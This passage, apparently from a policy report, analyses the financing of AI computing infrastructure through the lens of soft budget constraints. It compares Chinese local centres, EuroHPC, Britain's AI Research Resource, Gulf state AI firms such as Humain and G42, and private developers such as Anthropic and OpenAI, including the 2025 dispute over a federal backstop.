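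Whether the network becomes a rescue depends on who takes the risk. If it works as a broker, finding customers for a fee, the losses stay with the centres' owners. If the telecoms companies have to buy idle hours at a fixed price, phone customers will pay for the mistakes of local officials. A city platform in Wuxi gives some idea of what a broker can achieve. It connected 20 centres and arranged sales of 24 million yuan to 17 companies. That is 1.2 million yuan per centre, while a 1,000-chip centre can cost more than 30 million a year to run. The centres also sell time directly, so this isn't all their income.

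### EuroHPC and the gigafactories

The EU and its member states buy supercomputers together through EuroHPC, which they set up in 2018. For the largest machines, the EU pays up to half the cost of buying and running them, and the host country and its partners pay the rest. JUPITER, a machine with about 24,000 Nvidia chips at Jülich in Germany, cost about €500 million. EuroHPC paid half, and the federal government and the state of North Rhine-Westphalia paid a quarter each.

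Each funder gets computing time in proportion to its share. EuroHPC gives away most of its time through open calls in which experts rank the proposals. Start-ups and small companies can also get a modest number of chip-hours within days through the 19 AI factories. A city that wants such a machine has to persuade both its own government and EuroHPC, which makes overbuilding much harder than in China but also makes everything slower. In 2022, EuroHPC chose Jülich as the site for JUPITER and expected to install the machine the following year, but it did not open until September 2025.

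The planned AI gigafactories would work differently. In February 2025 the European Commission announced a €20 billion fund for four centres with about 100,000 advanced chips each, and in April it raised the number to as many as five. Public bodies would pay about a third of the building costs, and private companies would pay the rest and sell most of the computing time. By June 2025 the Commission had received 76 expressions of interest, covering 60 sites in 16 countries. It then postponed the formal call for bids from the end of 2025 to 2026.

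A 2024 European Court of Auditors report on the EU's AI spending found that EU-funded infrastructure, such as testing centres for AI products, had started late and had little effect so far. It also found that the Commission lacked a proper system for tracking what its AI investments achieved. Without one, officials can't easily tell whether a programme deserves more money or has only spent its budget.

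### Britain stops and starts again

Britain's AI Research Resource began with two publicly funded machines, Dawn in Cambridge and Isambard-AI in Bristol. The government paid £225 million for Isambard-AI, which has 5,448 Nvidia chips and opened fully in July 2025. Researchers and small companies compete for free access to the machines, and the government's AI Security Institute has priority. In January 2025 the government promised to expand the resource twentyfold by 2030.

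In October 2023 the Conservative government chose Edinburgh as the site for a larger project, an exascale computer, which can do a billion billion calculations a second, and promised £800 million for it. In August 2024, a month after winning an election, Labour shelved the project along with £500 million for the AI Research Resource. Ministers said the previous government had promised the money without budgeting for it. The University of Edinburgh had already spent £31 million on a building to house the computer. In June 2025 the government revived the project with up to £750 million.

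The cancellation is what the refinancing model predicts for a project at such an early stage. About 96% of the cost was still to come, so a government that wouldn't have started the project had almost no reason to finish it. The ministers who stopped it also hadn't approved it, so they had no mistake to hide. The change of government partly filled the role that an independent second funder has in the theory.

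The project hadn't overspent, and the new sum was slightly smaller than the old one, so the revival wasn't a rescue in the usual sense. But scientists had protested loudly, and they may have concluded that enough complaints can bring back a cancelled project. The state gets newer chips for the same money if it buys a machine a year later, so the main loss from the delay was the research that people couldn't do in the meantime.

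### Soft budgets without sales

When a centre gives its computing time away, the obvious sign of a soft budget is an overrun that the ministry pays for, but the centre can also waste money without overspending. Suppose a ministry grants a centre £50 million a year to provide 40 million chip-hours, or £1.25 an hour. If breakdowns or a badly organised queue reduce that to 24 million hours, each hour costs £2.08, but the centre has kept to its budget and nothing in its accounts looks wrong. After five years the ministry may replace the machine with a larger one without asking whether it should have rented the time instead.

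The useful figure is therefore the cost of each chip-hour that researchers receive. Isambard-AI's chips could provide about 48 million hours a year. Spread over five years, £225 million comes to 94 pence an hour if the chips are always busy and £1.89 if they are busy half the time, excluding any further running costs. A ministry could compare this hourly cost with commercial rental rates every year and publish the result.

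Long queues don't prove that a computing centre is worth its cost, since almost anything useful will attract a queue if it is free. Busy chips in Bristol may be worth less than they cost, just as idle ones in Guizhou may be. The queues also make the contrast with China look larger than it is, because Chinese centres charge for their time, and many of them would fill up too if they gave it all away.

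### For and against public compute

Researchers outside large companies can't afford much computing power. Some of the work they want to do, such as safety testing that might embarrass a developer or building models for languages with few speakers, has no commercial payoff. A public centre can support this work at little extra cost once its computer is built.

The case for independence grew stronger in June 2026, when the US government ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreigner access to its two most advanced models. The company couldn't quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it withdrew the models worldwide, and businesses and governments in allied countries lost access without warning (Woodward and Rogoyski, *Sovereign by necessity?*, 2026). A country with its own computing centres can at least run open-weight models that nobody can switch off from abroad.

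Woodward and Rogoyski think most states can achieve this much independence but cannot train models at the leaders' pace. They estimate that the cost of a leading model grows by a factor of 2 to 3.5 each year, so a budget that could pay for one today would cover between a quarter and a twelfth of one in two years. Public centres also depend on foreign hardware, since both JUPITER and Isambard-AI run on Nvidia chips. A government that lost access to American chips could keep using the ones it had, but they would still age.

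Critics of public computing centres point to slow purchasing and small scale. Isambard-AI took 22 months from announcement to full opening, which is quick for a public machine, while xAI assembled the first 100,000 chips of its Colossus cluster in about four months. JUPITER has only about a quarter as many chips. The critics are right if the aim is to compete with the largest companies, but the size of Colossus is irrelevant to a university group that needs 500 chips for a month.

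Governments could rent computing time for researchers from private companies instead of building centres, much as Chinese cities do with their vouchers. Rented time is easier to stop paying for, and the provider bears the risk that its chips become obsolete. But a government that rents has to compete for chips in a shortage, when researchers need help most, and it remains dependent on suppliers when it may want independence from them.

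### Who decides to build

In China, many local state centres stand empty while large private cloud companies are short of chips. Ownership may not fully explain this, since private investors who built speculative centres in the same years also lost money. State-backed centres in Ningbo and in Lichuan, a small city in the mountains of Hubei, report more than 80% use. Both are from CAICT's collection of success stories, so they are hardly typical, but they show that a local public centre can find users.

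Who bears the losses explains more. Chinese officials got credit for opening a centre, while financing vehicles took on the debts, which came due years later, perhaps after the officials had moved on. But European and British ministers don't personally bear the losses from their mistakes either, and their programmes didn't produce hundreds of empty buildings.

The power to start a project probably matters most. In China, hundreds of local governments could each build a centre without first finding customers or convincing a sceptical funder. In Europe, several governments have to agree, so they build too little to meet the demand for free computing time. European officials may be no better than Chinese officials at predicting demand, but they have never built enough capacity to test this.

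The gigafactories will change that. Dozens of sites are competing for them, national governments want them for much the same reasons Chinese provinces wanted theirs, and the operators will need paying customers. Private companies are supposed to carry most of the risk, which should help as long as governments don't promise to buy unsold computing time. China's rule that a project needs a signed purchase agreement before it goes ahead would be sensible in Europe too, provided the buyers aren't public bodies acting on a minister's orders.

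## State AI companies in the Gulf

In Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Qatar, the state owns AI companies as well as oil or gas companies, a sovereign wealth fund, telecoms firms and lenders. Any of the others can fund an AI company, so it could lose money for years without a ministry announcing a rescue. Saudi Arabia's Humain is the clearest case. The sovereign wealth fund that founded it has since brought in the state oil company as a shareholder, and a state infrastructure fund has started lending to it.

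### How a loss can disappear

Suppose a state AI company would lose $300 million a year if it bought and sold everything at market prices. Three other state bodies each make a deal with it.

| State body | Deal | Annual gain to the AI company |
|---|---|---|
| Oil company | Pays $350 million for computing time that would cost $200 million elsewhere | $150 million |
| Infrastructure fund | Lends $2 billion at 2% when a bank would charge 7% | $100 million |
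| Electricity company | Sells it power for $70 million less than other customers would pay | $70 million |

The AI company now reports a profit of $20 million. The other three together earn $320 million less, so the state eventually receives smaller dividends, but AI does not appear in its budget. If the oil company makes a profit of $100 billion a year, its share of the cost is 0.15% of that.

The deals amount to a rescue by the standard definition, even if no official decided on one. They also hide the company's true cost from the state. A minister who sees a profit of $20 million may decide to double the company's size, which would cost the country another $300 million a year.

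Many deals between state companies make commercial sense, since an oil company needs computing time and a sister company may be the cheapest supplier. The test is whether the oil company would have signed the same contract with an unrelated supplier. The European Commission applied a similar test before it cleared Italy's investment in ITA, but the Gulf has no equivalent body.

### Humain's shareholders and lenders

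The Public Investment Fund (PIF) founded Humain in 2025 and soon transferred its earlier AI company, SCAI, to it, according to a statement published by Zawya. In October 2025 the state oil company, Aramco, signed an outline agreement to buy a stake in Humain, and the deal closed on 1 November 2026. According to a joint statement by Aramco and PIF, reproduced in *Saudi Aramco acquires 49% of HUMAIN with $2.6 billion cash injection* (Abdel Azim, 2026), Aramco has 49% and PIF has kept 51%. Aramco is contributing about 9.9 billion riyals ($2.6 billion) in cash during 2026, along with AI, computing and digital assets.

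The cash goes to Humain as new capital. Aramco can easily afford it. Its free cash flow was $28.2 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Xinhua's *Saudi Aramco's adjusted net income up 9 pct in Q3* (2026), so the payment equals eight to nine days of free cash flow.

Outsiders can't tell whether Aramco paid a fair price, because the statement gives no value for the assets that either shareholder contributed. If the cash were the whole price, Humain would be worth about $5.3 billion. The Saudi government and PIF own about 97% of Aramco, so if Aramco overpaid by $1 billion, its other shareholders would bear only about $30 million of the cost, and the rest would move from one public account to another.

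Aramco has funded PIF on a much larger scale before. In June 2020 it paid the fund $69.1 billion for 70% of the petrochemicals company SABIC, according to Digital Refining's *Aramco completes its acquisition of a 70% stake in SABIC* (2020). When the sale closed, SABIC's shares were trading well below the price the two had agreed in 2019. The sale gave PIF money to invest without a grant from the finance ministry, though honouring a signed contract isn't a subsidy.

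Huang and Xu's argument that several funders can discipline a company better than one applies only if the funders are independent. The same people are in charge of Humain's two shareholders, PIF and Aramco. Yasir Al-Rumayyan is PIF's governor and Aramco's chairman. Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman, who runs the government, chairs both PIF and Humain.

Humain also borrows from the state. On 8 November 2026 the National Infrastructure Fund agreed to lend it up to 2.5 billion riyals ($667 million), according to Nexithon Technologies' *Saudi Arabia Finances the Grid Before the GPUs* (2026). Of this, $293 million is for chips needing about 25 megawatts, and $373 million is for substations and power lines that could serve up to 1 gigawatt, 40 times as much. Neither side has published the interest rate, the repayment period or the amount Humain has drawn.

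Building the grid connection first limits one kind of waste, because a substation keeps its value for decades, much longer than an idle chip. But the lender will then find it harder to refuse more funding, because it can't move or resell the substation if a data centre turns out badly.

The infrastructure fund requires that, by the time the financing closes, customers have contracted for at least half of a project's capacity or are in advanced negotiation for it. The negotiation option is a weak test, since almost any developer can find somebody to negotiate with.

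Another partner, the telecoms group stc, is majority-owned by PIF and holds 49% of a data-centre venture with Humain, according to Arab News' *Saudi Arabia aims to become world's largest AI token exporter*. Money can also flow out of Humain. In July 2026, Humain agreed to sponsor Al-Nassr, a football club that PIF took over in 2023. The deal may be ordinary advertising, but it could also be a way to support the club.

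### What Humain has built

Humain initially aimed for 1.9 GW of data-centre capacity by 2030. The shareholders' statement of November 2026 raised the target to 3 GW. All data centres in Saudi Arabia had a combined capacity of 467 MW in early 2026, according to official figures cited by Hancock (2026) in *Saudi's Humain turns to outside investment*.

Humain launched its first computing infrastructure based on AMD chips on 31 August 2026. The larger sites are still at an early stage. The table draws on Asharq Al-Awsat's *HUMAIN Project Gets a Boost as Al-Moammar Adds 200 MW* (2026) and MEED's *Humain and DataVolt start Oxagon data centre work* (2026) and *Humain tenders 100MW Riyadh AI data centre* (2026).

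| Site | Size | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| Data centres built by Al-Moammar | 250 MW | Humain enlarged the contract from 50 MW in August 2026 |
| Oxagon, on the Red Sea | 100 MW, of a planned 1,500 MW | Construction started by September 2026 |
| Riyadh | 100 MW, with an option for 200 MW | Humain was still seeking a builder in October 2026 |

Together these sites would provide 450 MW, or 15% of the 2030 target. Humain also plans to install, starting in the last quarter of 2026, about 27,000 more Nvidia chips that would use up to 84 MW, according to EconoTimes' *HUMAIN Plans Up to 84 Megawatts of AI Capacity With NVIDIA* (2026).

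In *The 'Switzerland' of AI* (Martin, 2026), Humain's chief executive, Tareq Amin, says data centres cost $11–12 million per megawatt to build, so 3 GW would cost $33–36 billion. The infrastructure fund's chip loan comes to another $11.7 million per megawatt. If that is close to the full price of the chips, filling 3 GW would bring the total to about $70 billion, although some customers will buy their own chips. Aramco's cash would cover less than a tenth of the construction cost alone.

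The joint statement mentions "attractive margins" but gives no revenue or profit for Humain. Amin says the company sells all its capacity before deploying it. If so, it differs sharply from China's local computing centres. The evidence so far is mixed. Humain has set aside 50 MW of the new Nvidia capacity for an unnamed American customer, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026). At Oxagon, the cloud company Nebius has signed only a preliminary agreement for up to half of the first 100 MW, according to Telecompaper's *Nebius signs up for Humain, DataVolt project at Oxagon mega campus*.

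Amin also says that computing in Humain's data centres costs customers about 30% less than elsewhere. Cheap electricity can't explain all of that if Humain supplies the chips. If one megawatt of capacity needs $11.7 million of chips that last five years and an $11.5 million building that lasts 20, these cost about $2.9 million a year, ignoring finance and cooling. Electricity at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour adds $0.7 million. Cutting its price to 5 cents lowers the total by 7%, and even free electricity would lower it by only 19%. The rest of the discount would have to come from cheaper construction, cheaper capital or a lower profit, and the last two may be subsidies. If customers bring their own chips, the building and the electricity make up most of the bill, so a 30% discount is easier to reach without a subsidy.

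### Outside money and the xAI shares

Amin wants shareholders to provide 30% of Humain's finance and outsiders 70%. He told Martin that the company is getting close to that split but hasn't reached it. The American investment firm Blackstone has committed $3 billion to Humain's data centres. Arab News' *From launch to IPO* adds that Humain has hired Goldman Sachs to arrange at least $5.3 billion for data centres and chips, and plans to raise $2.5 billion for a fund that will invest in them. Humain intends to list its shares in Riyadh and New York by 2029.

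Lenders secure much of this borrowing on contracts with large technology companies, Amin said in Martin (2026), *Saudi AI firm HUMAIN to launch giant global VC fund this year*. This imposes discipline, because a data centre without a customer won't get the loan. But the discipline applies only to the project being financed. A lender whose loan is secured on a large American company's contract has little reason to care whether Humain's Arabic model or its laptops make money. Some lenders may also care less about the contracts than about PIF and Aramco's backing of the borrower.

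A stock market listing would put more pressure on Humain, because it would have to publish audited accounts and outside shareholders could sell. Kurt Davis of the consulting firm Alvarez & Marsal told Hancock that a 2029 listing would bring in public investors while most of the construction spending was still to come. Like any funder of a half-finished project, those investors would have to decide whether to put in more money, and the state could pay if they refused.

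Humain's largest known investment so far is the $3 billion it put into xAI, Elon Musk's AI developer, in February 2026. That was more than all the cash that Aramco is contributing in 2026. SpaceX bought xAI shortly afterwards, and Humain's stake became SpaceX shares. Amin called the investment "a home run". PIF has disclosed a SpaceX holding of $26 billion, though it's unclear how much of that comes from Humain. A gain on Humain's shares could cover losses on data centres for years, much as China Mobile's phone profits could, but it would not show whether Humain can run a data centre.

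xAI is also a prospective customer, since the two companies have a plan to develop 500 MW in Saudi Arabia. Humain intends to repeat the pattern with a venture capital fund of $10 billion or more, which will back only companies that agree to use Saudi data centres or bring staff to the country. Suppose the fund invests $100 million in a start-up that then spends $40 million on Humain's chips. Humain reports $40 million of revenue, but it has paid for the sale itself. The start-up may still succeed and justify the investment. Until it does, its custom is poor evidence that Humain's computing is worth the price.

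### G42, MGX and Stargate UAE

Abu Dhabi's main AI company is G42, founded in 2018. Its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, is the UAE's national security adviser and a brother of the country's president. Its investors include Mubadala, one of Abu Dhabi's sovereign wealth funds, and Microsoft, which paid $1.5 billion for a minority stake in 2024 and took a seat on the board. That year Mubadala and G42 founded MGX, an investment company that Sheikh Tahnoon also chairs. MGX has bought shares in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI.

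G42 builds computing infrastructure as well as the models Abu Dhabi is known for, such as K2 Think. In May 2025 it announced Stargate UAE, a 1 GW cluster on a planned 5 GW campus in Abu Dhabi. G42 would build the cluster, and OpenAI and Oracle would operate it. The first 200 MW was due in 2026.

OpenAI has ties to the same owners, as MGX owns shares in it and G42 is building its data centre. In November 2026 a G42 subsidiary signed a five-year agreement to bring OpenAI's models to government agencies, businesses and schools in the UAE, according to Blake (2026), in *Saudi Aramco Buys $2.6B Stake in HUMAIN*. If the cluster struggled, Abu Dhabi could help it by ordering more AI services for schools, and the payment would look like education spending.

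G42 executives have held preliminary talks with American companies about selling a majority stake, Hancock reports, citing Bloomberg. Under the refinancing model, a sale would harden G42's budget constraint more than any loan agreement could, because the American owner would decide whether to provide more money. Abu Dhabi could still provide the money itself, as the Italian state did for Alitalia after private owners had taken over. G42 appears to want a sale to secure its supply of advanced chips after 2027. Until then, the United States lets it buy them without a licence unless its structure changes.

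Qatar's sovereign wealth fund set up an AI company, Qai, in 2025. Qai and the Canadian investment firm Brookfield have announced a $20 billion partnership to build AI infrastructure. If Brookfield invests its own money, it would have a reason to reject bad sites, unless the state has promised to cover its losses.

### Who can refuse

American export licences limit what Gulf companies can build, however much their owners are willing to spend. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department allowed Humain and G42 each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips. Humain has also agreed not to let Chinese developers train frontier models on its machines, and G42 agreed to remove Chinese equipment before Microsoft invested in it. These strict conditions concern security. Washington has no reason to stop a loyal partner from wasting money on American chips, and doing so would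 reduce Nvidia's sales.

Foreign customers have more useful power because they can leave if prices rise or the service is bad. They can also leave for reasons outside managers' control. In March 2026, during the war between the United States and Iran, drones hit two Amazon data centres in the UAE, and another strike damaged one in Bahrain. Amazon moved customers' work to other regions. Amin told Martin that Humain had seen no fall in demand.

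The war weakens budget discipline even at data centres it doesn't damage. After a drone strike, a government would be right to pay for repairs, since the managers weren't at fault. But a manager whose data centre was already half empty could blame the war for the lack of customers, and the government would struggle to prove otherwise.

State customers impose the least market discipline on state AI companies. Aramco expects to use Humain's infrastructure throughout its operations, but it now owns nearly half of Humain, and the two companies have the same chairman. If Aramco finds a better service elsewhere, its managers will have to weigh Aramco's costs against Humain's revenue.

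### Dubai World

Lenders to Gulf state companies have wrongly expected a government rescue before. On 25 November 2009 Dubai's government asked the creditors of Dubai World, its holding company for ports and property, to wait at least six months for repayment. The company had about $59 billion of liabilities and had borrowed heavily to build during a property boom. Many lenders had assumed that the government would back its debt, but a senior finance official said that Dubai had never guaranteed it and that creditors shared responsibility for having lent the money.

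Dubai had little oil and couldn't easily pay, but Abu Dhabi, its richer neighbour in the UAE, could. On 14 December, the day Nakheel, Dubai World's property company, had to repay an Islamic bond, Abu Dhabi provided $10 billion. Nakheel used $4.1 billion of it to pay the bondholders in full. The UAE's central bank had already bought $10 billion of Dubai's bonds in February. In 2014 Dubai's lenders renewed the whole $20 billion at 1% interest.

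The banks did worse than the bondholders. Under a plan creditors accepted in 2010, Dubai World restructured $24.9 billion of debt. It would repay the $14.4 billion it owed banks over five to eight years at low interest, while the government turned $8.9 billion of its own claims into shares. The banks were to get back every dollar they had lent, but the delay and the low interest made their loans worth less. For example, if a bank accepts 3% interest for eight years on a $100 loan when similar loans pay 6%, the loan is worth about $81, so the bank has lost 19% without writing off any of the debt.

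Dubai World's budget constraint was therefore soft for the company, which survived under state ownership, and fairly hard for its banks. The refinancing model explains part of this. The first funder had run out of money, and the second, Abu Dhabi, decided which debts to pay. It prevented a public default on an internationally traded bond, which would have hurt the whole country's reputation. Foreign lenders to today's AI companies may conclude that a Gulf state will protect them if their loss would be embarrassing enough.

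### Profitable state firms

Other Gulf state firms have long been profitable and well run, which the theory of the soft budget constraint would not predict. Steffen Hertog, a political scientist at the London School of Economics, tried to explain their success in *Defying the Resource Curse* (2010). His leading example is SABIC, which Saudi Arabia founded in 1976 to turn gas from its oil fields into chemicals. SABIC built its plants with foreign partners such as Exxon and Shell, sold some of its shares to the public in the 1980s, and earned more than $5 billion in both 2007 and 2008.

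Hertog gives two main reasons. The first is that Gulf monarchies never had the populist movements that brought governments to power in countries such as Algeria and Egypt, where the public came to expect jobs and cheap goods from state companies. Gulf citizens also expected state jobs, but ministries supplied them, so firms like SABIC could hire only the staff they needed. The second is that rulers could make economic policy without bargaining with parliaments or interest groups. A king who wanted a profitable chemicals company could appoint able managers, protect them from ministries and judge them by profit.

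Kuwait, which has had an active elected parliament, did less well with its state firms. In 2008 its government withdrew from a $17.4 billion joint venture with the American company Dow Chemical after members of parliament objected, and it later had to pay Dow more than $2 billion in damages. In Shleifer and Vishny's terms, Kuwaiti politicians gained more from interfering.

A weakness in the argument is that SABIC bought its gas at a fixed price far below the world price, so part of its profit was a transfer from the state, its owner. But many state firms in oil-rich countries have had cheap energy and lost money anyway, so Hertog's explanation is still needed.

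Some of his conditions hold for AI. The Gulf monarchies still face little pressure from voters, and data centres are of little use for handing out jobs. The most powerful man in Saudi Arabia also protects Humain's managers.

Humain's performance is hard to judge because the ruler has so many aims for it that nearly every result satisfies one of them. SABIC was easier to judge because it had one job and its products had world prices. Humain runs data centres, trains an Arabic model, sells laptops and an operating system, plans driverless lorries, invests in start-ups and sponsors football. Its owners want it to diversify the economy, win prestige and strengthen ties with Washington. If the data centres lose money, its managers can justify the loss by pointing to the alliance with the United States, and they may be right.

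Shielding a state company from ministries also doesn't shield it from the ruler. Amin told Martin that he was balancing construction against customers' orders but would "absolutely accelerate" if the Crown Prince asked. A SABIC manager in the 1980s might have said the same, but the ruler then had less reason to ask because he mainly wanted profit.

Humain has at least been realistic about models. Amin said that Humain trained Allam, its Arabic model, on about 4,000 chips, compared with the hundreds of thousands at OpenAI, and that the company would rely on open models from other developers for now. A company driven only by prestige would probably have promised a frontier model.

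Cheap energy also helps AI companies less than it helped SABIC. Gas is the main raw material of basic chemicals, so a low price gave SABIC a large advantage for decades. Most of the money in AI computing goes on chips, for which Gulf buyers pay the same as everyone else.

### Spending cuts at the Public Investment Fund

PIF's money does have limits. Its largest projects include Neom, a new region on the Red Sea whose centrepiece, The Line, was to be a city 170 kilometres long. Bloomberg reported in April 2024 that planners had cut their forecast of The Line's 2030 population from 1.5 million to fewer than 300,000. In its 2024 accounts, the fund wrote down its biggest construction projects by about $8 billion, or 12%. In 2026 many Saudi projects were still scaling back, according to Martin, and Davis told Hancock that PIF had been explicit that its companies must draw less on the state.

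These cuts are good evidence that the Crown Prince will shrink a project he has championed, but weaker evidence that he would do the same to AI, which seems to have gained from them. As Berglof and Roland's model implies, a ruler who now prefers data centres to desert cities would cut the cities anyway. Humain is building its first 100 MW of data centre capacity in Oxagon, an industrial district of Neom, which also gives a troubled project a tenant.

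Contractors also benefit from further spending. El Chmouri and Sazonov (2026), in *Saudi brothers mint billion-dollar fortune from AI boom*, describe two brothers whose technology company has made them about $1.4 billion richer. This does not prove favouritism, but people who earn this much from construction are likely to oppose stopping it.

An order to draw less on PIF hardens Humain's budget constraint only if the replacement funders can refuse it money. Blackstone can, but Aramco's $2.6 billion and the infrastructure fund's loans come from the same state as PIF's money, so PIF's share of the cost could fall while the kingdom's total spending on Humain rose.

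## Private AI companies, government stakes and the expectation of rescue

Blackstone can refuse to give Humain more money because it invests its clients' capital, and they want it back. The leading private AI companies depend mostly on investors like Blackstone, so they ought to face harder budget constraints than a state company does. But many of them have lost money for years. Some get funding from their own suppliers, and some belong to technology groups that can cover AI losses with profits from advertising or software. In November 2025 a senior executive at OpenAI suggested that the US government might guarantee the industry's borrowing.

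### Losses that investors cover

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published detailed accounts in October 2026 before listing its shares. It made a net loss of $80.7 billion in the first half of the year on revenue of $16.3 billion, according to *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026). Of that loss, $72.4 billion was a non-cash accounting charge, recorded because notes that investors could convert into shares had become more valuable. Its operating loss was $693 million, down from $2.1 billion a year earlier, and its operations brought in $3.9 billion of cash. An accounting charge also made up $34 billion of its $42 billion loss in 2025, according to *'We must pay Google the difference'* (Dina, 2026).

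Surviving years of losses is one of the four signs of a soft budget constraint, but investors had reasons to keep covering Anthropic's losses. In the last quarter of 2025, the company earned less from customers than it spent on computing. In the second quarter of 2026, it earned $11.6 billion and spent $5.6 billion, according to *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026). Investors could see this improvement and negotiated a price for their money, whereas Hungarian officials covered a firm's losses whether or not it was improving.

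Investors have still been generous. Anthropic raised $65 billion in May 2026, and its stock market listing in November raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The company will need the money because it has signed contracts for $630 billion of computing, and Tully reports that it can't cancel 70% of that, or $441 billion. Its $122 billion of cash and short-term investments, plus the listing proceeds, would cover less than half of the amount it can't cancel. If the payments fell evenly over five years, they would come to $88 billion a year, nearly twice what Anthropic was earning from customers in mid-2026.

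Woodward and Rogoyski think most frontier developers have more debt relative to their income than other industries would tolerate. Anthropic's obligations are mainly contracts to buy computing power, but the effect is similar. If revenue falls short, investors can refuse to put in more money, and the managers can't cut their biggest cost to match.

Outside shareholders also have little power over Anthropic's managers between funding rounds. The seven co-founders control the company through a special class of shares, so an unhappy shareholder can sell but can't replace the founders. Almost all the discipline on managers comes from the need to raise more money.

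Investors do sometimes stop funding an AI company. Inflection AI, a California start-up, raised $1.3 billion in June 2023 to build models that would compete with OpenAI's. Nine months later Microsoft hired two of Inflection's founders and most of its staff, and paid a reported $650 million to license its technology. Investors got a good part of their money back, a milder outcome than bankruptcy, but Inflection stopped competing to build the most advanced models and nobody continued the original project.

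An investor who refuses to put more money into a company loses only what it has already invested. A government usually has more to lose. Suppose a developer needs $1 billion to survive and would never repay it, and that hospitals and tax offices would face $2 billion of disruption if its model disappeared. Private investors would refuse because they wouldn't bear the disruption. The government would pay, whether or not it owned any shares. A government can therefore acquire this responsibility through heavy public use of a private company's product as well as through ownership.

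### Suppliers and parent companies

The companies that sell computing to AI developers stand between outside investors and the state, and several of them also fund the developers. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, cites Amazon filings that record $8 billion invested in Anthropic through convertible notes between 2023 and 2025, and an option to invest up to $5 billion more. Amazon has also agreed to lend Anthropic money, which becomes available as Amazon delivers computing capacity. Nearly half of Anthropic's revenue comes through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which also compete with it.

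Suppliers will sometimes fund a developer when an outside investor would not. Suppose a developer needs $1 billion, and whoever provides it can expect $0.7 billion back. An outside investor would refuse. A cloud company would provide the money if it knew the developer would spend it all on the company's computing, which costs the company $0.5 billion to provide on machines that would otherwise stand idle. Its net cost would be $0.5 billion, less than the $0.7 billion it expects back.

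If other customers were waiting to rent those machines at full price, the computing would be worth $1 billion to the cloud company, and it would refuse too. This is roughly the situation in 2026, when advanced chips are scarce. Suppliers are therefore likely to be strict with developers during a boom and lenient in a slump, when they have idle machines to fill, though a deep slump would also leave them less able to afford leniency.

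AI developers inside large corporate groups don't have to seek outside funding. Google can pay for its Gemini models out of advertising revenue, and Meta can do the same for its Muse models. xAI can draw on its parent, SpaceX, which earns money from rockets and satellite internet and raised $75 billion when it went public in June 2026. Maskin and Xu's argument about conglomerates applies to all three.

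These groups are reaching the limits of what they can fund from their own cash. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2025) expected large technology companies to pay for much of the AI infrastructure themselves, with about half of the money coming from outside, mostly as debt. Google was planning to raise $80 billion for AI by June 2026, according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026). A group that borrows has to convince lenders as well as its own executives, though lenders to a company as profitable as Google have little reason to care whether its AI division makes money.

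Private AI companies vary in how soft their budgets are. Budgets are probably softest at divisions whose founder controls the parent company, and they are hardest at start-ups with no supplier or parent backing them.

### The dispute over a federal backstop

Lenders and managers might still expect the government to step in once private money runs out. The best-known evidence came from OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, at a Wall Street Journal conference on 5 November 2025. She described a possible role for the federal government in financing AI computing, including a guarantee "that allows the financing to happen". OpenAI had by then made commitments of about $1.4 trillion over eight years, while its revenue was running at about $20 billion a year.

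Critics attacked the idea immediately. Friar backed away from it the same day, saying that the word "backstop" had muddied the point and that American strength in technology would require the private sector and government to play their parts. Brookings' *OpenAI floats federal support for AI infrastructure* (2025) covers both her original remarks and her clarification.

David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, replied the next day that there would be "no federal bailout for AI". He reasoned that the country had at least five major developers of frontier models, and that if one failed, others would take its place. The government did want to make permits and electricity easier to get. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, then wrote that the company neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centres, and that taxpayers should not rescue companies that make bad decisions.

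Altman had recently told the economist Tyler Cowen that he expected the government to become the insurer of last resort for AI. He explained that he had meant disasters such as a large AI-assisted cyberattack, not data centres that nobody needed.

A loan guarantee would have softened OpenAI's budget directly. Suppose a company borrows $10 billion for data centres. It has a 10% chance of defaulting each year, and lenders would recover half their money if it did. They expect to lose 5% a year, so they add about $500 million to the annual interest. If the government guarantees the loan, the company saves most of that $500 million, and the government takes on an expected loss of about $500 million a year. Nothing appears in the government's budget until the company defaults. The lenders also lose their reason to check whether the data centres will find customers.

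The episode is weaker evidence of an expected rescue than it looks. If lenders had been sure that the government would protect them, they would have charged OpenAI very little for risk, and a formal guarantee would have been worth little. The interest that Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, showed in a guarantee suggests that lenders were not sure. But she raised the idea in public, so she clearly didn't consider it absurd.

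OpenAI had asked for other support a week before the dispute. In a letter to the White House dated 27 October, it proposed extending a 35% tax credit for chip factories to AI data centres, AI server makers and electricity grid parts. It also asked for grants, loans and loan guarantees for manufacturers in the supply chain. After the letter attracted attention, Altman defended the request as very different from a loan guarantee for OpenAI.

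Altman had a point. A tax credit leads companies to build too much, but it doesn't make them careless about what they build. Suppose a data centre costs $10 billion and is expected to bring in $8 billion. No one would build it without help, but a tax credit of $3.5 billion would turn the expected loss into a profit of $1.5 billion. The credit wastes public money, but the amount is fixed in advance. If the centre brings in only $4 billion, its owner bears the extra loss, whereas a guarantee would pass much of it to the state.

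Brookings compares the request to the 19th-century transcontinental railways, which the government supported with land and 30-year loans. The railway companies then borrowed privately against the same assets and charged farmers monopoly prices on routes without competitors, and Congress created a regulator in 1887. Brookings concludes that companies receiving public support for AI infrastructure should have to serve all customers on fair terms. That would address the companies' power over customers, but a company that served everyone fairly could still expect a rescue.

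### AI borrowing and the wider economy

Sacks's argument follows the same logic as the cuts in South Korea's contest, and it works if one company fails at a time. If a fall in demand hit all five companies at once, no healthy rival would be left to take their customers.

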